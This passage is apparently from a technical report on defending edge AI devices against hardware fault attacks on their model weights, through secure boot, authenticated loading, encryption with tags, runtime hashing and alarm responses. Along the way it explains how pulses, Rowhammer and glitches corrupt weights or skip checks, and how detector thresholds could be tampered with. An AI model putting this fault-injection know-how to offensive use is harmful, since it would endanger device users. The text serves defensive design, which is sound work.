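A certificate applies only to the part the laboratory examined, which is often the chip that stores the keys. A door lock can contain a certified key chip and still run its face recognition on an ordinary microcontroller.

### Secure boot and model loading

Secure boot checks the program before it runs. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, describe it as the verification of cryptographic signatures during start-up. A typical sequence has four steps:

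1. Code in permanent memory starts first. It holds the manufacturer's public key.
2. This code hashes the firmware in flash and checks the manufacturer's signature on that hash.
3. If the signature is valid, the firmware starts. Otherwise the device stops or tries a spare copy.
4. The firmware checks the model in the same way before loading it.

The permanent code is the device's root of trust. Regenscheid notes that nothing can detect misbehaviour in a root of trust, so it has to be secure by design. A glitch that makes the processor skip the decision in step 3 could start a program the attacker chose, which could then switch off every later check.

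Step 4 is easy to forget. If the model is part of the firmware image, step 2 covers it. But many products load the model later from a separate file, so the manufacturer can update it without replacing the firmware. Without step 4, such a device can pass secure boot and then load altered weights.

The device should also copy the model from external flash into RAM first, and then hash the copy it will use. If it hashes the model in flash and then reads it again to make the copy, an attacker could change the data during the second reading only. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that someone who can probe the connection between a chip and its external memory can also modify the data passing over it.

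A valid signature also doesn't show that a model is current. An older model may still have a valid signature despite a weakness that the manufacturer has since fixed. Regenscheid requires firmware updates to block unauthorised rollbacks to a version with a known weakness. To do the same for models, the device can compare the model's signed version number with a counter that only goes up.

Both checks run once, at start-up or when the model loads, so they miss everything that happens afterwards. They also accept weights that already contained a backdoor when the manufacturer signed them, as in the LATCH attack.

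### Encryption hides weights but doesn't show changes

Memory encryption mainly prevents theft of the weights. DRAM keeps its contents for a short time after the power goes off, and Lee and colleagues describe attacks in which an attacker removes the memory and reads it in another machine. If the weights are encrypted, the attacker gets only random-looking data.

Encryption alone doesn't reveal that stored data has changed. One common method compares each byte with a secret byte and stores a 1 where their bits differ and a 0 where they match. The weight 12 is 00001100, so with the secret byte 10110101, the memory holds 10111001. If an attacker flips the top bit, the memory holds 00111001, which the device decrypts to 10001100, or −116. The same flip in unencrypted memory would cause the same error, and the attacker doesn't need to know the key or the weight.

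Other methods encrypt 16 bytes together, so flipping one stored bit turns 16 weights into random numbers. The attacker loses control over the error but does more damage. Every random byte is a valid 8-bit weight, so the network keeps running without raising an alarm.

To detect changes to encrypted weights, the device needs an authentication tag for each block, or redundancy inside the encrypted data, like the parity bits in the chip by Maji and colleagues. The check runs whenever the chip reads a block from external memory, so it covers both that memory and its connection to the chip. It does not detect faults in the chip's own memory after the weights have been decrypted there.

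Placing the memory in the same package as the processor removes the exposed connection between them. Lee and colleagues report that some security analyses of graphics processors therefore treat such memory as trusted. That trust may be reasonable if the attacker can only tap the connection, but an attacker with a laser or an electromagnetic pulse can inject faults without an exposed wire.

### Isolated execution and small number formats

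Isolated execution, which TRACES gets from ARM's TrustZone, continuously prevents malicious programs from rewriting the weights or switching off a detector. According to Sen and Dasgupta, this isolation slows the device, can still leak information through side channels, and is not fully supported on many microcontrollers.

Isolation controls which software may access what, but it doesn't block physical faults. The two sides of the isolation boundary usually share a power supply, so a voltage glitch can disturb both. Rowhammer can flip bits in the victim's memory even when the attacker has no permission to write there.

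The isolated part may also exclude the accelerator. Lee and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls the main processor's operating system may be able to reach the data sent to the accelerator without attacking the accelerator itself. A device that checks its model on the main processor and then sends it to the accelerator has to protect both the check and the transfer.

Small number formats make a random fault less harmful without checking for one, but a single pulse could still ruin the 8-bit classifiers that Breier and colleagues tested. These formats make detection more necessary because faults no longer produce the invalid numbers that would serve as a warning.

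### A model that changes while the device is idle

A camera at an entrance might keep a 1 MB model in RAM and run it only when somebody approaches. Even if the camera passes every check at start-up, an attacker could later corrupt the model by firing an electromagnetic pulse at the camera while nobody is there. This example is hypothetical, but pulses had the same effect on an idle Neural Compute Stick.

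| Time | Event | Log entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 08:00:00 | Firmware and model pass their signature checks | Boot number and both hashes |
| 08:00:01 | A reference image gives the stored scores | Test passed |
| 08:10:00 | The hash of the weights in RAM matches | Check passed |
| 08:10:20 | A pulse changes the weights | Nothing, unless a sensor raises an alarm |
| 08:10:40 | A visitor arrives and the network gives a wrong answer | Answer and confidence |
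| 08:11:00 | The hash no longer matches | Check failed, with the damaged blocks |
| 08:11:01 | The camera reloads the model, checks it and repeats the reference test | Reload and both results |

The regular hash detects the damage 40 seconds after the pulse, 20 seconds too late to affect the visitor's result. Checking stored column sums could have caught it during the visitor's inference, in time for the camera to withhold the answer. An activation monitor might also have caught it if the change was large enough. Secure boot would detect nothing even at the next restart, because the copy in flash was never corrupted.

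An investigator can see from the log that the model was intact at 08:10:00, so only one answer is in doubt. Without the regular check, the network could keep giving wrong answers until somebody reloads it. Kučerák and colleagues note that in many products the wrong answers may continue for the rest of the application's life. A camera that runs 30 inferences per second and restarts once a month could produce up to 78 million answers from a collapsed network.

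Because nobody can read the loaded weights back from a Neural Compute Stick, the host computer has to do the testing and reloading. Regenscheid's draft allows a component without its own checks to rely on another one, as long as the second component meets the same guidelines and the two communicate securely. Without these safeguards, an attacker who controls the host could report that every test passed.

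### Reloading without losing the evidence

Reloading ended every collapse of the Neural Compute Stick, but it works only if the stored copy is intact. The camera should check the signature again when it reloads, because a pulse may also have hit the flash chip or disturbed the copying. If the copy in flash is damaged, the camera needs a second copy or a download. Regenscheid recommends supporting both local and network recovery, since a device may be offline when it needs to recover.

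Reloading also overwrites the damaged weights, which are the best evidence of what happened. Regenscheid advises keeping a copy of the attacked data where practical. A small device may not have room for a second copy of the model, but it can save just the damaged parts. If it divides a 1 MB model into 256 blocks of 4 KB, with a 16-byte tag for each, the tags take up 4 KB and identify the damaged blocks.

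The pattern of changed bits can help identify the cause. A single flipped bit could come from a stray particle or a precise laser. Whole rows of identical bytes look more like the effect of the electromagnetic pulses that Breier and colleagues fired at a memory chip.

Regenscheid also warns of an endless cycle of attack and recovery if the device restores the same vulnerable firmware each time. A physical attacker can cause the same cycle even if the firmware isn't vulnerable, by firing another pulse after each reload. The device should count its reloads and change its response if they become frequent.

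### Which response fits which alarm

The response should depend on which check failed and how often.

| Response | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the inference | One alarm, and the weights still match their hash | Doesn't help against a fault that the attacker can repeat |
| Reload the model | The weights or the reference scores are wrong | Interrupts service and overwrites evidence |
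| Switch to a safe mode | The reload fails, or alarms continue | Reduces what the device can do |
| Lock the device | Strong evidence of repeated attempts | Lets an attacker disable it |
| Erase the keys | Someone has opened the protective case | The device needs new keys before it works again |
| Report | After every confirmed alarm | Needs a connection |

Erasing keys protects secrets such as an encrypted model, but it doesn't correct a wrong answer. The erased keys may include the one that authenticates the log, so the device should write a final log entry before erasing them.

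Recovery can be automatic or manual. Regenscheid considers automatic recovery faster after an attack on many devices at once, while manual recovery gives an administrator time to collect evidence. His draft also suggests that a device that detects corruption it can't repair should alert someone, stop working, or both. That is sensible for a PC, but stopping may be the most dangerous response for a device that moves or keeps a patient alive.

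The survey *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also argues that robots and vehicles need a way to limit the harm after a failure, because physical actions are usually irreversible. It suggests injecting faults and measuring how often the fallback routine succeeds and how long it takes. A car at 120 km/h travels 167 metres in five seconds, the time limit of the watchdog in the Neural Compute Stick experiments. A vehicle can't wait that long for a restart, so its fallback has to be running already.

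| Device | After one alarm | If alarms continue | What to avoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security camera | Drop the answer and reload the model | Keep recording and alert a guard | Switching off the recording |
| Infusion pump whose network adjusts the dose | Hold the last safe dose and repeat the inference | Use a fixed dose set in advance and call a nurse | Stopping the pump or erasing its keys |
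| Car | Use a second computer or another sensor | Slow down and stop in a safe place | Restarting the only working system while moving |

The safe mode should not depend on the component that triggered the alarm. For example, a pump should not use a damaged network to calculate its fallback dose.

### Alarms as a way to disable a device

Triggering an alarm is much easier than causing a useful fault. At a sensitive spot on the Neural Compute Stick, 800 of 1,536 pulses had a measurable effect. If a device detected all such effects and locked itself after ten alarms, an attacker could lock it with about 19 pulses, which would take just over a minute and a half at five seconds per pulse.

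Locking the device after an alarm gives little extra power to an attacker who holds it, since that attacker could also smash it. The danger is greater if people can trigger alarms without touching the device. An activation monitor may react to an unusual picture, so a burglar could hold such a picture in front of a camera until the camera shuts down. A program elsewhere on the system could also cause a shutdown using Rowhammer.

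A device should therefore respond in ways that are hard to undo only when it has evidence that an attacker can't easily fake remotely. A broken wire in the case is good evidence. A failed hash check is better evidence than an activation alarm because an input image cannot cause it, though Rowhammer or a stray particle still can. An activation alarm alone should trigger at most a repeated inference and a check of the weights.

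This conflicts with the attempt limits that protect against a persistent attacker. The lock on a safe can impose a long delay after a few alarms, because the safe still protects its contents while it stays closed. A pump has to keep running, so its designer must allow more attempts and rely more on the fixed dose limits.

### What the monitor needs from the other layers

A detector can't be trusted if an attacker can change its settings. If an attacker raises the alarm threshold from two standard deviations to 20, the detector keeps running but almost never raises an alarm. In BARE-AI, secure boot helps the detector mainly by protecting these settings. Only trusted firmware can write them, through a path that secure boot sets up, so an ordinary program can't change a threshold or switch off a counter.

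The thresholds are also specific to each model. If an update replaces the model but not the thresholds, the device may raise constant false alarms or miss real faults. The manufacturer can avoid this by signing the model, its thresholds, its reference scores and its hashes together. The keys for the log and any authentication tags belong in the isolated part of the chip.

Rahaman and colleagues argue that protecting a monitor adds little overhead because the monitor needs only a few kilobytes of memory. Standard error-correcting codes add 12.5%, which is 512 bytes for a 4 KB monitor but about 1.5 MB for the 8-bit weights of ResNet-18. Codes that correct several flips per word need more space, but still little for a monitor. They compare this to a hardware root of trust, where a small, well-protected part supervises a large one that would take a lot of resources to protect equally well.

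The argument is sound for memory faults, but size matters less for the other faults. A check code on the stored settings doesn't detect when the processor skips the instruction that acts on the alarm. BARE-AI can halt the affected part of the chip and report the incident, but an attacker could target either step.

A server can also check the monitor remotely. Sen and Dasgupta describe remote attestation, in which a device proves the state of its software before it joins a network. If the proof includes the monitor's settings, the server can refuse a device whose detector is off. Like a hash, the proof covers only the device's state when it was produced, so the server should request a new one from time to time.

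### Layers against the four kinds of fault

Stored weights have the most protection. Faults that corrupt arithmetic or skip instructions get past almost every layer except the enclosure, the sensors and the checks that run during the computation. "Passes" means the layer neither stops nor detects the fault.

| Layer | Changed stored weights | Data changed in transit | Wrong arithmetic | Skipped instruction |
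| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enclosure | Hinders probes and lasers | Hinders probes and lasers | Supply glitches pass | Supply glitches pass |
| Secure boot | Detects changed firmware at start-up | Only during its own check | Passes | Passes |
| Authenticated model loading | Detects changes made before loading | Detects changes on the way to RAM | Passes | Passes |
| Encryption alone | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
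| Encryption with tags | Detects changes when the chip reads a block | Detects changes outside the chip | Passes | Passes |
| Isolated execution | Stops ordinary software writes only | Stops ordinary software access only | Physical faults pass | Physical faults pass |
| 8-bit numbers | Limits the size of each error | Limits the size of each error | Limits each stored result | Passes |
| Regular hash of the weights | Detects changes at the next check | Passes | Passes | Passes |
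| Stored column sums | Detects most changes at the next inference | Detects most changed weights | Detects most errors in linear layers | Detects most skipped additions, but not a skipped check |
| Reference images | Detects changes that affect their scores | Only during the test | Only during the test | Only during the test |
| Sensors | May detect the disturbance | May detect the disturbance | May detect the disturbance | May detect the disturbance |
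| Log | Records alarms and test results | Records alarms | Records alarms | Records alarms, unless the fault skips the logging call |
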